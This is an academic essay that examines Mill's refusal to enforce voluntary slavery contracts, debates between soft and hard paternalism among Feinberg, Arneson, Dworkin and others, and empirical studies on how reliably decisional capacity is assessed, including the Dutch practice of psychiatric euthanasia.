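Dworkin did not ask the state to maximise freedom, and his demands for strong evidence and the least restrictive means would probably prevent a ban on fried food. But those demands do not follow from the value of future freedom. They need some other support, most obviously the person's right to decide.

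### When a voluntary choice has to be a rational one

Arneson argued against Feinberg that a strict test of voluntariness confuses voluntary choices with rational ones. The argument applies best to Feinberg's 1971 standard, which was modelled on Aristotle's deliberate choice. Someone who meets that standard will usually choose what serves his aims, so a seriously imprudent choice is evidence that the chooser overlooked a fact, gave way to a mood or reasoned badly. If the state may stop every choice with such a defect, it may stop most choices that are bad for the chooser, and soft paternalists would reach nearly the same results as hard paternalists.

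Arneson denied that a choice must be calm and deliberate to be a person's own. He thought impulsive or irrational acts can express a settled character, or the kind of person someone wants to be. He later gave the example of a driver who races along a foggy road and may stand by his decision even if he crashes. If a policeman stopped him, the driver might object that it was his life and no one else's. Arneson took this as the driver's sincere demand to run his own life, even though he had not deliberated at all.

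Suppose a man has made every major decision of his life within an hour. He married a woman he met on a train, sold his house to join a circus, and now offers to become the permanent slave of a preacher he heard this morning. A court using Feinberg's early standard would say that he had not thought about it enough. Arneson could reply that this man never thinks about anything for long, so the court is requiring him to act out of character before it will recognise his choices.

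The court can fairly reply that people can accept being impulsive without accepting everything that follows from it. If the man has not noticed that the contract is permanent, he has not chosen to be a slave for ever, even if signing was typical of him. The court could therefore ask only whether he understands the main terms. But he could pass that test in five minutes, and Feinberg needs a much stricter one to turn away nearly everyone who wants to sell himself.

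In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg lowered his standard of voluntariness and insisted that people can voluntarily make unreasonable choices. Arneson replied in 2005 that this leaves soft paternalists open to their own criticisms of both rival views. They may criticise hard antipaternalists for letting people ruin themselves, but they would allow it too if the choice were voluntary enough. They may also criticise hard paternalists for overriding people's right to run their own lives, yet they override that right themselves when a choice falls short of the standard. They could try to avoid these objections by raising the standard until nobody could voluntarily choose what is bad for him, but they would then be testing for rationality after all.

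Even Feinberg's lower standard can affect what people want for its own sake, because, as Arneson points out, a factual mistake can give someone a basic desire as well as a bad plan. Suppose a woman wants to devote her life to serving a man because she believes he once rescued her from a fire. If she learned that someone else had rescued her, she would no longer want to serve him. On Feinberg's theory, the state could hold her back until she knew the truth, and telling her the truth would remove the desire. This comes close to judging her by what she would want if she were better informed. But the state has to identify a fact she has got wrong, and if she still wants to serve him after learning the truth, Feinberg would let her do so.

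Arneson also thinks that soft paternalists overrate voluntary choice. A lucky person can have an excellent life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale, and an unlucky person can choose carefully every time and still meet repeated disasters. Feinberg can accept this, because he protects voluntary choices for being the person's own rather than for turning out well.

### Slavery contracts and usury

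If Mill's stated reason conflicts with his ban and tests of voluntariness are too intrusive, defenders of the ban need another reason to void slavery contracts. Arneson suggested unequal bargaining power, since people generally agree to slavery contracts, as they do to usurious loans, when they bargain from a much weaker position. He thought this reasoning realistic enough to support whatever laws against slavery contracts and usury are justified, which left open whether all of them are.

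Feinberg illustrates the argument with a famine. A starving man will pay almost anything for a loaf, so a trader can demand his life savings. The man wants to eat and to keep his savings. If the state limits the price of bread, it helps him do both by stopping the trader from exploiting his hunger, so it does not overrule his judgement about his own good.

Dworkin's 1971 essay, by contrast, classes usury laws as paternalistic because they prevent people from taking loans they may want. Whether he or Arneson is right depends on what lenders do once the law is in force. Suppose a lender could make a profit at 10% interest but asks for 60% because the borrower has nowhere else to go. A legal limit of 20% gets the borrower the same loan for less, so he has no reason to object. But if he is so risky that nobody will lend to him for less than 60%, the limit leaves him without a loan. He may well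 object, and the law then needs another defence, perhaps a paternalistic one.

The same question arises when a rich man offers a starving man food in return for lifelong slavery. If the courts would not enforce the contract, the rich man might offer the food for a year's work instead, and the starving man would eat without becoming a slave. But if the rich man will accept only slavery, he will keep his food, and the law will have taken away the starving man's only way to eat. Arneson's argument is therefore strongest where buyers can profit from ordinary labour, as they usually can.

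Hudlin classes limits on interest rates as indirect paternalism, which restricts one person for another's benefit. He suggests that Mill's unresolved argument for punishing the keepers of gambling-houses might also cover lenders who charge exorbitant interest. On this approach, a state could act against the buyers of slaves while leaving alone the people who sell themselves.

Feinberg agreed that Arneson's argument would work if would-be slaves were typically desperate. Laws against slavery contracts would then be an extreme case of laws against usury and extortion, and the state might even punish people who advertised for slaves or privately approached the desperate. But the most persuasive examples of rational consent Feinberg could think of involved benevolent people offered millions of dollars, not starving people offered bread. He thought people had more typically been forced to agree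 to servitude in times of anarchy, when they needed the protection of powerful lords, as after the collapse of the Roman Empire. He concluded that Arneson's explanation was probably not realistic for the United States of his day.

This reply shows that the most rational seller would not be desperate, but it does not show that most sellers would be like him. Someone with heavy debts or a sick child seems a likelier applicant than someone who wants to fund medical research by becoming a slave. A law designed for the likely applicants could reasonably rest on unequal bargaining. The argument from unequal bargaining still fails for the benevolent volunteer, who could refuse the ten million dollars and be no worse off. Feinberg covers him by conclusively presuming that no seller's consent is voluntary. Arneson's 1980 position would require enforcing his contract unless there were a reason against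 it that concerned other people.

### A standard that rises with the danger

Feinberg's revised standard requires a choice to be more voluntary as the possible harm becomes worse, which invites the suspicion that he has let the state consider the person's good after all. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, develops the suspicion by describing Feinberg's view as a rule about which reasons count. Normally, the fact that stopping someone would save her from injury is a reason to stop her. If her choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg treats that reason as invalid, so it has no weight, however severe the injury.

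Grill tests this rule with a new version of Mill's bridge. A calm, mature and intelligent woman who wants to live knows the general condition of a bridge and decides it is safe. Some onlookers with the same information have thought about it more thoroughly and are convinced the bridge will collapse. Her choice to cross is highly voluntary apart from one miscalculation. If it is voluntary enough, Feinberg's rule forbids the onlookers to stop her for her own good, and she will almost certainly die.

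Feinberg can avoid this result by saying that a risk of death requires a choice even more voluntary than hers. Grill thinks this is reasonable, but he points out that the danger to her then partly determines whether her choice is protected. Her good can therefore override her liberty in what he calls a "roundabout way".

In a simple model of the objection, soft and hard paternalists interfere in exactly the same cases. Let *v* be how voluntary a choice is, from 0 to 1, and let *h* be how bad the expected harm is, from 0 to 10. Suppose a soft paternalist interferes when *v* is less than *h*/10. A hard paternalist weighs the harm against the person's liberty, and gives liberty a weight of 10*v* because he thinks a more voluntary choice deserves more respect. He interferes when *h* is greater than 10*v*, which is the same condition. If slavery has a harm of 9, both would stop a seller whose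 choice scores 0.8 and leave alone one whose choice scores 0.95.

Now suppose that the hard paternalist gives liberty a weight of only 8*v*. He would stop every slavery contract, because a harm of 9 outweighs even a fully voluntary choice. The soft paternalist cannot go that far. No test of voluntariness can require more than a fully voluntary choice, so he must let people make such a choice however bad the outcome.

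Feinberg's best answer to the objection is that he accepts this limit even when the choice seems bizarre. Some people want a surgeon to remove a healthy leg. The loss is grave and permanent, so on Feinberg's theory the choice must meet a very high standard of voluntariness. Officials may check whether the person is deluded or under pressure, and whether he understands what living with one leg would involve. But if he passes, they may not raise the standard again because nobody in his right mind would want such a thing, since that would treat his aim itself as the defect.

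According to Arneson, Feinberg used cases like this, in which an informed person voluntarily acts on desires that others find perverse, as a "litmus test" for telling liberals from paternalists. Arneson disagrees with Feinberg's verdict on these cases but praises him for not claiming that such choices could never really be voluntary.

Feinberg's reason for raising the standard is weaker. His aim of preventing harm that people have not truly chosen explains why officials should check more carefully when more is at stake, as a pharmacist does with a prescription for morphine rather than cough syrup. It does not clearly explain why the choice itself must be more voluntary. If a perfect test showed that one man's choice of jam and another's choice of slavery were equally voluntary, fear of making a mistake would give officials no reason to treat the men differently.

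Feinberg could answer that a person has to choose everything that makes an outcome harmful. A man who chooses slavery is choosing decades of obedience and possible cruelty, so he may have overlooked far more than he would in choosing a jam. The standard would then rise because there is more to understand, not because officials disapprove of slavery. But this explanation does not work for every serious harm, since most adults understand the effects of a fatal dose of poison better than they understand a mortgage.

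Grill gives an example in which requiring more voluntariness for riskier choices seems to rank two cases wrongly. He compares a carefully planned suicide, undertaken for philosophical reasons, with a game of Russian roulette among five people. The suicide is five times as risky, so Feinberg's theory accepts a much lower degree of voluntariness for the game. Grill finds this absurd and would instead ask what sort of liberty is at stake and how valuable it is. To answer that question about a slavery contract, an official would have to judge whether the seller's purpose was worthwhile, and Feinberg wanted to keep that judgment out of the decision.

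Grill also develops Arneson's complaint that too much depends on a small difference in voluntariness. The harm of slavery counts in full against letting a seller go ahead if his choice falls just below the threshold of voluntariness, but not at all if it falls just above. Grill suggests that opponents of paternalism could avoid this jump by giving the harm less weight the more voluntary the choice is. This would make their theory easier to accept, but a court would then give some weight to the seller's own good in almost every case, which is a mild form of hard paternalism.

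Young teenagers raise a related difficulty. They can run their own lives to some extent and care about doing so, yet most people think adults may sometimes coerce them for their own good. Grill asks why we should weigh a teenager's liberty against her welfare, but not consider an adult's welfare at all when his liberty is at stake. Feinberg can say that adults are generally more competent, but competence is a matter of degree, and some fifteen-year-olds reason better than some forty-year-olds.

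### Arneson's turn to hard paternalism

Arneson eventually gave up Mill's ban on paternalism. In "Paternalism, Utility, and Fairness", he argued that the ban could be unfair even if Mill's case for it succeeds on its own terms. As Pérez Salazar explains, Arneson thought that freedom is dangerous and that people are not equally able to handle it. The most able may enjoy all the benefits Mill described, while the least able may end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Arneson found it unacceptable to make the least able worse off, even if the more able gained more than the least able lost.

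In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Arneson openly defended hard paternalism and wrote that his 1980 attempt had been neither very consistent nor very successful. His claim that Dworkin and Feinberg had departed from Mill could still be right, but if Mill's principle is mistaken, they were not wrong to depart from it. Arneson now objected that Feinberg had not departed from it far enough.

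In the argument about fairness, Arneson simplifies by dividing people into good and bad choosers. A perfectly prudent person has almost nothing to gain from a paternalistic law, while a bad chooser may gain a great deal. How well people choose depends partly on their genes and upbringing, which they did not choose. Soft paternalism protects bad choosers only when their choices are not voluntary enough, and many of their worst choices are voluntary. If society should give priority to helping the badly off, it has a reason to accept some hard paternalism. Arneson suggests that opposition to hard paternalism looks like an ideology of the good choosers.

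He also attacks the idea that a right could rule out paternalism no matter how much good the paternalism would do. A seat-belt law and a religious government that dictates every important decision in people's lives both restrict people for their own good, but the seat-belt law takes away very little of a driver's control over her life. Arneson thinks it fanatical to insist on the right when the loss of control is that small and the benefit is enormous. He notes that Feinberg would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and asks why harm to oneself should be a good reason for a tax but no reason at all for a criminal law. Mill was stricter than Feinberg and opposed taxing alcohol to discourage drinking.

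Arneson's main counterexample is Tom, whom he calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost a job he wanted, or his partner has left him, or someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. He is sane and knows that he would get over it, but he wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. Feinberg's theory implies that Tom has a right to do so and that others would be wrong to stop him by force.

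Arneson rejects this conclusion. He argues that being alive is normally a precious opportunity, and that everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of it, for himself or for others. The duty weakens as illness or extreme old age makes continued life less valuable, so a dying patient in great pain may end his life, but Tom may not. Arneson admits that the duty is vague and would consider coercion only when someone egregiously fails to fulfill it.

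*Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, a 2005 reply in *Legal Theory*, accepts that Arneson's proposal fits people's intuitions about such cases. But it argues that the proposal involves an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, which has drawbacks. On this concept, something can be in Tom's interest because it meets an ideal of how people should live, whatever Tom wants. Feinberg had held that a person's good depends mainly on his own basic desires, even if what he most wants is to count blades of grass on courthouse lawns. Arneson thinks this made it easier for Feinberg to put a person's right to decide ahead of his good, because overriding someone's good seems less serious if his good is only the satisfaction of his desires.

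Arneson's hard paternalism does not by itself justify Mill's rule about slavery contracts. He distinguishes vicious imprudence, which benefits nobody, from virtuous imprudence, in which a person reasonably sacrifices his own interests to help others, and says that paternalist policies should target only the vicious kind. Such policies could fairly target a man who sold himself in a sulk, but not Feinberg's benevolent volunteer or the father who sells himself to pay for his daughter's operation. The volunteer and the father would also satisfy Arneson's duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, because people can fulfil it by benefiting others. A hard paternalist who wanted to void their contracts as well could argue that laws have to be simple and that courts could not reliably tell these men from foolish sellers, but that argument, like Feinberg's, relies on the mistakes that officials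 are likely to make.

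## Whether refusing to enforce the contract is paternalism at all

Dworkin, Feinberg and Arneson disagree about when the state may override a person's choice for his own good. Other philosophers think Mill's rule about slavery contracts does not raise this problem, because a court that refuses to enforce a contract does not interfere with anyone's liberty.

John Hodson made this case in a short 1981 article, claiming that the law's refusal "does not prevent anyone from living in *de facto* slavery" (quoted in *Harm to Self*). A man can still get up when his master tells him to, ask permission before he leaves the house and spend his whole life on his master's work. Brown (1989), in *More on Self-Enslavement and Paternalism in Mill*, also argued that non-enforcement does not change the would-be slave's liberty, and noted that Vinit Haksar had defended Mill's consistency similarly ten years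 earlier. Archard (1990), in *Freedom Not to be Free*, denied that the refusal is paternalistic, because the state stops nobody from living as he wishes.

As Pérez Salazar points out, the law may allow gambling and still refuse to enforce gambling debts. A man who loses a hundred pounds at cards is free to pay, but the winner cannot sue him if he doesn't. Few people would say that such a law forbids playing cards.

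Mill's own account of liberty gives this view some support. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* stresses that his principle limits compulsion and control, and a court that declines to enforce a contract uses neither. Lovett, in *Mill on consensual domination*, attributes to Mill the negative conception of liberty, on which a person is free to the extent that others do not interfere with him. On that conception, the threat to the slave's liberty comes from enforcement, because a constable would be sent to bring him back.

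Feinberg accepts much of this. In *Harm to Self* he separates legal duties from legal powers. A law against theft imposes a duty and punishes people who break it. The law of wills gives people a power, since anyone who signs the right document before witnesses can decide who inherits his house. If the courts ignore a badly drafted will, its writer has not broken any law. Mill's rule likewise withholds the power to sell oneself into slavery without making the attempt a crime.

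Refusing to enforce the contract affects the criminal law indirectly. If an extreme slavery contract were valid, a master who locked up, beat or even killed his slave could argue in his defence that the slave had agreed in advance to anything the master might do. If the contract is void, the master has no such defence, so the slave cannot legally permit his master to hurt him. Feinberg replies that the slave could not do so before the sale either, so the refusal takes away no liberty he once had.

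### What the seller loses

The obvious reply is that some people want a contract because it would bind them. The buyer who pays ten million dollars in advance wants to know that his slave will stay, and Frederick's lazy servant wants others to hold him to his decision. Saunders adds that Mill's rule presumably also stops the parties from arranging private enforcement, such as hired guards. If nobody will sign without assurance that the other side will comply, slavery contracts become "effectively impossible". Obeying a master for as long as one likes is a poor substitute for a binding contract, just as permission to live in a house until the owner changes his mind is a poor substitute for buying it.

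In 1986, Feinberg compared the refusal to the law's failure at the time to provide marriages for same-sex couples or for groups of three. Such people could live together anyway, and he thought they could not convincingly complain that the law infringed their liberty. But in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional guarantee of liberty gives same-sex couples a right to marry, although no law by then stopped them from sharing a home. The comparison now weakens his argument, because a state can seriously wrong people by withholding a legal power, even if it threatens nobody with punishment. That does not give anyone a right to a slavery contract, since marriage today, unlike slavery, leaves both spouses with their rights and a way out.

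Hodson's argument would also imply that some paternalistic policies are not paternalistic. Suppose a state refused to enforce any contract signed by a woman, in order to protect women from bad bargains. It would punish no one, and women could still carry out their agreements if the other party trusted them. But few people would trust them with a loan or a lease, and the state would plainly be treating them as children.

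Dworkin's later definition of paternalism, which Pérez Salazar quotes, can apply to a refusal to enforce the contract. It covers omissions as well as acts, and interference with autonomy as well as with liberty, as long as the motive is the good of the person affected. Whether a refusal is paternalistic therefore depends on the court's reason for it. One judge might refuse to return a runaway because she thinks slavery is ruining him, and another because she will not let the police spend their time hunting runaways. The result is the same for the slave, but only the first judge is acting paternalistically.

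Mill looks more like the first judge, since he presents the law as setting the slavery contract aside because it injures the person who made it. Saunders makes a similar point against Hodson and Brown, that even if Mill was wrong to think non-enforcement denies anyone liberty, he was still prepared to limit liberty here. Hodson and Brown defend the rule well, but their defence doesn't show that Mill's stated reason for it isn't paternalistic.

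### Harm to a slave who wants to leave

Mill's rule matters mainly when the slave wants to leave, and Ten argues from this fact in his chapter, available on the Victorian Web. He imagines a man who voluntarily sells himself for life. After a few years the man detests his condition, the work has damaged his health, and he refuses to obey. If the master goes to court and wins, the law's sanctions will help one person harm another who no longer consents.

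Ten thinks that enforcing a slavery contract lies between harm to oneself and harm to others. A boxer who takes a punch consents to the fight while it is going on, and the victim of a mugging never consented. The slave consented once but has since changed his mind. Ten suggests on Mill's behalf that holding him to the contract can count as harm to others, so a court that refuses to enforce it is applying the harm principle, not making an exception to it.

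An American court had reasoned similarly during Mill's lifetime. In 1821 the Supreme Court of Indiana released a woman who had bound herself to serve as a housemaid for twenty years and then wanted to leave. It held that, although she had entered the contract willingly, forcing her to perform it would produce involuntary servitude, which the state's constitution prohibited.

Ten's reading fits the form of Mill's rule well. It explains why the law leaves a contented servant alone and helps only one who wants to leave. It does not require doubt about the original consent, and it allows a person to spend his whole life voluntarily as another's slave.

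Ten holds that preventing harm to others is a permissible reason for the state to act but not always a sufficient one, so courts have to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of intervening. He thinks the harm of perpetual slavery is grave enough to justify intervening. But he would let courts enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal frequently and limited what the master could demand without the slave's present consent. Such a contract would not differ radically from others that restrict a person's freedom, because the slave could regularly choose to leave.

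This concession shows how much of the argument depends on weighing. Suppose a servant signs for six months and wants to leave after two. If the court holds him to the remaining four, it helps the master impose work on someone who no longer consents, just as it would by enforcing a contract for lifelong slavery. Ten can say that four months is a much smaller harm and that people need to be able to rely on contracts. But then his case depends on the length and severity of the servitude as well as the withdrawal of consent.

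### Whether an earlier choice binds a later self

Feinberg would deny that the runaway has withdrawn his consent in any way that counts. In *Harm to Self* he starts with easy cases, such as a man who asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests, then mumbles at five that he has changed his mind. The friend should drag him out of bed, because the earlier request was clear-headed and the later one isn't. If, however, someone in a deep but temporary depression makes a friend promise to do something irrevocable, then recovers and calmly asks the friend not to do it, the friend should follow the later request.

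The hard case is when a person's earlier and later decisions conflict and are equally voluntary. Feinberg then favours the earlier decision if it was meant to be irrevocable. He argues that someone at fifty is the same person he was at thirty, and that promising would make no sense otherwise. If a man cannot give up later liberties for benefits he wants now, he has much less control over his life as a whole.

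The law professor Donald Regan had tried to avoid this conclusion by treating a person whose values have changed as, for some purposes, a different person. On this view, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and becomes prudent after a terrible accident has harmed someone else, her later self. The same reasoning could protect a slave who came to value his freedom, since the earlier self who sold him would count as someone else.

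Feinberg and Ten both reject Regan's argument. Feinberg points out that the injured cyclist keeps her name, her marriage and her debts, and has merely become more careful. Ten imagines a man who embezzled money and assaulted someone, and who a decade later is honest but still violent. Regan would punish him for the assault but not for the embezzlement. But if the assailant and the honest man are two people, the state cannot jail the assailant without also jailing the innocent man who shares his body. Ten adds that an accident that kills the cyclist at once leaves no later self to be harmed, so Regan's argument would allow the state to protect her from injury but not from death.

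Ten therefore needs to show that a master can wrong the person who agreed to the arrangement. Medical consent offers some support for this. A patient who has agreed to an uncomfortable examination can tell the doctor to stop, and her signature on a consent form does not entitle the doctor to continue. Feinberg could answer that the patient, unlike the slave, never gave up her right to change her mind. But many people would think that the doctor should stop even if the patient had signed a promise never to object. If they are right, nobody can give up in advance the right to withdraw consent to another person's control of his body, and a slavery contract is an attempt to give up that right for life.

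Feinberg tests his view on a case from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent. Years later he has become a conservative and begs her to let him keep the land. Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, because her husband wanted it to guard against a change of mind. But Feinberg allows that she might rightly break it out of pity if keeping it would make her husband severely and permanently miserable.

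A court could treat a runaway slave in the same spirit, accepting that he has a real obligation but declining to send him back to a life of misery. This would not be paternalism in the usual sense, because the slave is asking for release. But it would put his welfare and present wishes ahead of his earlier choice, which Feinberg regards as authoritative.

### Coolie contracts and the interests of other people

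Pérez Salazar cites Mill's letter to Henry George about Chinese labourers as evidence against Ten. The labourers, then known as coolies, signed up for a fixed term, after which they could go home or settle. If Mill called even these contracts slavery and wanted to make them a crime, he might not have accepted the renewable contracts that Ten would enforce.

The letter appears in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVII* among Mill's letters of October 1869, and Mill later gave its date as the 23rd, though Pérez Salazar dates it to 1871. Mill repeated its main point to other correspondents in January and February 1870, saying that the only special restriction he had proposed on Chinese immigration was a ban on bringing in labourers under such contracts.

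Mill's wording causes some difficulty for Ten. Mill objected to any contract that bound the immigrants "to the service of particular persons", and did not suggest that a shorter term would make it acceptable. Ten could reply that a worker bound to one employer far from home lacks frequent chances to leave and has little say over what the employer demands, so he would not enforce these contracts. The letter also concerns very poor migrants, and Mill may have thought differently about a servant who could easily find another job.

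The letter is a bigger problem for the claim that refusing to enforce a contract leaves everyone free. The contracts were already void, yet people went on making them. Mill wanted the authorities to take pains to tell the immigrants that the agreements did not bind them, which suggests that he thought many did not know. If a labourer believes that the police will bring him back, that belief may keep him there as effectively as real enforcement would. Telling him that the contract is void is like putting a label on poison, but a criminal penalty goes much further.

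Even so, the letter does not show that Mill would punish people for their own good. He was partly concerned with competition, and thought that without these contracts Chinese immigration was unlikely to grow large enough to seriously harm American labour. Preventing harm to others is the kind of reason the harm principle requires.

Pérez Salazar thinks Mill had reasons of this kind for opposing slavery contracts generally: servile labour distorts the market in which free people work, and the power to command slaves corrupts their masters. Mill also held that property rights exist only because society agrees to uphold them, and he listed slaves among the things "in which no proprietary rights ought to exist at all". A buyer who asks a court to enforce a slavery contract is asking the state to create property in a human being. On this view, a court that refuses is deciding what the state's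 power is for, and need not judge what is good for the seller.

Feinberg's description of enforcement in *Harm to Self* strengthens this argument. The state would have to organise the manhunts that troubled Dworkin and also prosecute people who encouraged slaves to escape, helped them or withheld information about them. A woman who let a runaway sleep in her barn might go to prison, though she was not a party to the contract. These burdens would fall on other people no matter how freely the slave had sold himself.

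Feinberg mentions two further reasons that do not depend on the slave's own good. One comes from nineteenth-century arguments against letting people risk destitution. If a person's gamble ends in misery, his neighbours must either pay to rescue him or get used to watching him suffer, which would make society callous. The other is that owning a person is inherently immoral, so the law should stop anyone from being a master. Feinberg doubts that this argument would survive scrutiny, and says that a follower of Mill could not use it, because it would have the law enforce morality as such.

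The harm to third parties gives Mill a strong reason for his rule, even when nobody doubts the seller's consent. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the slavery passage. Saunders notes that Mill believed slavery debased masters as well as slaves and could have argued from that, but that his actual arguments concern the effect on the slave.

### Saunders's principle of non-consensual harm

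Saunders proposes to change the harm principle so that the slavery rule becomes an application of it. He thinks Mill should have replaced "harm to others" with non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it, as the only harm whose prevention justifies interfering with someone's liberty. Mill already protects conduct that affects other people with their consent, and Saunders argues that consent is also the reason to protect conduct that affects only the person himself. People usually accept the harm they knowingly do to themselves, as a boxer accepts his opponent's blows.

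The unsafe bridge fits this principle easily, because the walker does not consent to a fall he does not foresee. The principle also makes sense of Mill's treatment of children and delirious people. Mill excludes them separately, but Saunders can say that they cannot validly consent to serious harm.

Saunders admits that Mill did not state the principle this way. He suggests that Mill overstated his opening claim on purpose, and cites Mill's essay on Jeremy Bentham, where Mill defends writers who say slightly too much in one sentence and correct it in the next. This is possible, but Mill never says he used this technique in *On Liberty*. He could also easily have mentioned non-consensual harm to oneself when he listed the people his principle does not protect.

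Slavery is harder to fit under Saunders's principle, because the seller knows what he is signing. If a court doubts his consent, the principle allows it to delay while it investigates. Once the seller has proved that his consent is genuine, the harm is consensual and gives the court no reason to refuse him. The court could still refuse him to protect other sellers whose consent it might misjudge, but that is Feinberg's argument from official error, and Mill does not make it. To explain why Mill's rule has no exception for sellers who prove their consent is genuine, Saunders needs the stronger claim that nobody can consent to slavery. He attributes this claim to Mill and, like Lovett, reads him as accusing the seller of contradicting himself.

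John Locke argued in 1690 that a man "cannot, by Compact or his own Consent, enslave himself to anyone" (quoted in Ellerman 2024). He reasoned that a man does not have power over his own life, so he cannot give that power to a master, just as he cannot sell his neighbour's horse. If Locke is right, a court need not test the seller's state of mind, because even perfect consent would transfer nothing. But Mill says that each person is sovereign over himself, so he can hardly use Locke's premise. Locke was also writing about masters who could kill their slaves at will, and his argument may not cover a contract that withheld this power.

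Mill's own argument does not show that consent is impossible. He writes that the seller "abdicates his liberty", and people can abdicate. A king uses his royal authority to give up the throne, and he can without contradiction be king when he signs and a private citizen afterwards. Likewise, the seller is free when he makes the contract and unfree later. Feinberg makes the same point with the example of a Canadian parliament voting to join the United States.

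If consent to slavery were impossible, Saunders's principle would also permit more interference than Mill's rule does. A contented servant who obeys his master without any contract would be suffering non-consensual harm too, so the state might be entitled to break up the arrangement, whereas Mill leaves such a servant alone.

Saunders would do better to claim only that a person can consent to another's commands but cannot make that consent irrevocable. Any harm to a servant who obeys willingly would then be harm he consents to, but a slave whom the police dragged back after he left would be harmed without his consent. This claim gives the same result as Mill's rule and brings Saunders close to Ten. It also exposes him to Feinberg's objection that a person who is sovereign over his life should be able to bind himself for the future.

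### The readings compared

These readings can imply that a court should refuse to enforce an ordinary slavery contract but still differ on whether it should enforce one made by a volunteer who has proved that he is sane, informed and under no pressure.

| Reading | Does the refusal interfere with the seller? | Does he choose voluntarily? | Would a court bind a proven volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|
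| Dworkin in 1971 | Yes | Yes | No, because he would lose his future freedom |
| Feinberg | Not with his liberty in the usual sense, though it may unfairly restrain a true volunteer | Possibly, but courts presume that he does not | Yes in principle; no while courts cannot reliably identify volunteers |
| Arneson in 1980 | Yes | Often not fully, because he bargains from a weak position | Yes, unless this would harm other people |
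| Hodson, Brown and Archard | No | He may; the argument does not depend on it | No, but he may serve without being bound |
| Ten | Not paternalistically, because it prevents harm to an unwilling person | Yes at the sale, but he no longer consents when he wants to leave | Not for life; yes under a limited contract with frequent renewals |
| Pérez Salazar | No; society declines to create a property right | He may; the argument does not depend on it | No |
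| Saunders | Yes, as Mill saw it | No, if consent to slavery is impossible | No if consent is impossible; yes if it was only doubtful, unless a general rule is needed to protect others |

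## How well consent can be tested in practice

Feinberg's case for refusing every slavery contract depends on the factual claim that tests of consent are too unreliable to trust when a person stands to lose everything. No modern court examines people who want to become slaves, but doctors and officials often test consent to other grave acts, including irreversible ones such as ending a patient's life or removing a healthy kidney.

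### Whether assessors agree about capacity

Doctors test a patient's decision-making capacity when they doubt that she can make a particular decision. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) explain in their systematic review, *Assessment of decisional capacity*, that most tests assess four abilities. A patient whose gangrenous foot may need amputation has to understand what the operation involves, appreciate that the danger applies to her, compare the options consistently, and express a choice.

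Many clinicians use no standard procedure to judge whether a patient can make her own decisions about treatment, and the test involves no waiting period. A patient who passes may refuse treatment for a physical illness even if her doctors think her foolish. If a patient fails, someone else decides for her.

Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, tested how far assessors agree by studying 55 people newly admitted to a London psychiatric hospital. Two interviewers saw each patient separately, one to seven days apart, and judged whether the patient could decide about treatment. They agreed in 91% of cases. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.82.

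One interviewer thought 24 patients lacked capacity and the other thought 25 did. If the hospital had let patients decide only when both interviewers approved, 28 would have passed, compared with 31 or 30 under either interviewer alone. The interviewers must therefore have disagreed about five patients, and requiring a second opinion would have excluded only two or three more patients than relying on one.

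The conditions favoured agreement between the two interviewers, since both used the same structured questions and many patients the researchers approached did not take part. Agreement between the interviewers and the ward staff was much lower, with a kappa of 0.51. When senior clinicians judged the transcripts, they differed mainly over how much inconsistency a capable person may show. Some thought a few sensible answers were enough to show capacity, while others took anything beyond trivial contradictions as a sign of incapacity. Cairns and colleagues thought assessors were probably readier to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment.

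The 2007 review *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* covered 37 papers and also found high agreement between assessors. But in an older study, *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. They reached 98% agreement about the healthy people but only 56% about the patients, with a kappa of 0.14.

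A written standard for consent does not settle how capable a person must be to meet it. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* (2001) applied two sets of pass marks to the same patients. When the marks were based on healthy people's scores, 84% of the patients failed on at least one ability, compared with 62% when the marks were based on experts' judgements. A court applying Feinberg's "voluntary enough" standard would face the same problem, because the standard is stricter for someone agreeing to slavery than for someone taking out a loan but includes no pass mark for either.

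Feinberg's benevolent volunteer would probably resemble the healthy people in the 1997 study, about whom the physicians hardly disagreed. Assessors would find it harder to judge a confused or depressed seller. A seller whose creditor had threatened him might pass all four parts of a capacity test, since a frightened man can still understand and reason. Some of the 23 tests that Kupsch and colleagues reviewed include questions about pressure, but most mainly assess thinking.

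### Requests to die

Under Dutch law, a doctor who ends a patient's life must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and doctor and patient must agree that there is no reasonable alternative. A second, independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion. The legal criteria set no waiting period. A regional committee reviews each case after the death.

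If the suffering is psychiatric, the review committees also expect an independent psychiatrist to assess the patient's competence. Bosma, Mink and colleagues report in *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide* (2024) that 64% of Dutch physicians cannot imagine ever performing euthanasia for a psychiatric patient. Doctors are allowed to refuse, and many patients then turn to a specialist centre, which granted 10% of the psychiatric requests it received between 2017 and 2022. Because of the centre's backlog, patients have waited up to two years for it to consider their requests.

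*Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016) reviews the published summaries of 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014. The doctors disagreed in 16 of them (24%). They disagreed about the patient's competence in eight cases and about whether further treatment was futile in 13. Most of these patients died with the disagreement unresolved. The euthanasia review committees found that the doctor had broken the rules in only one of the 66 cases.

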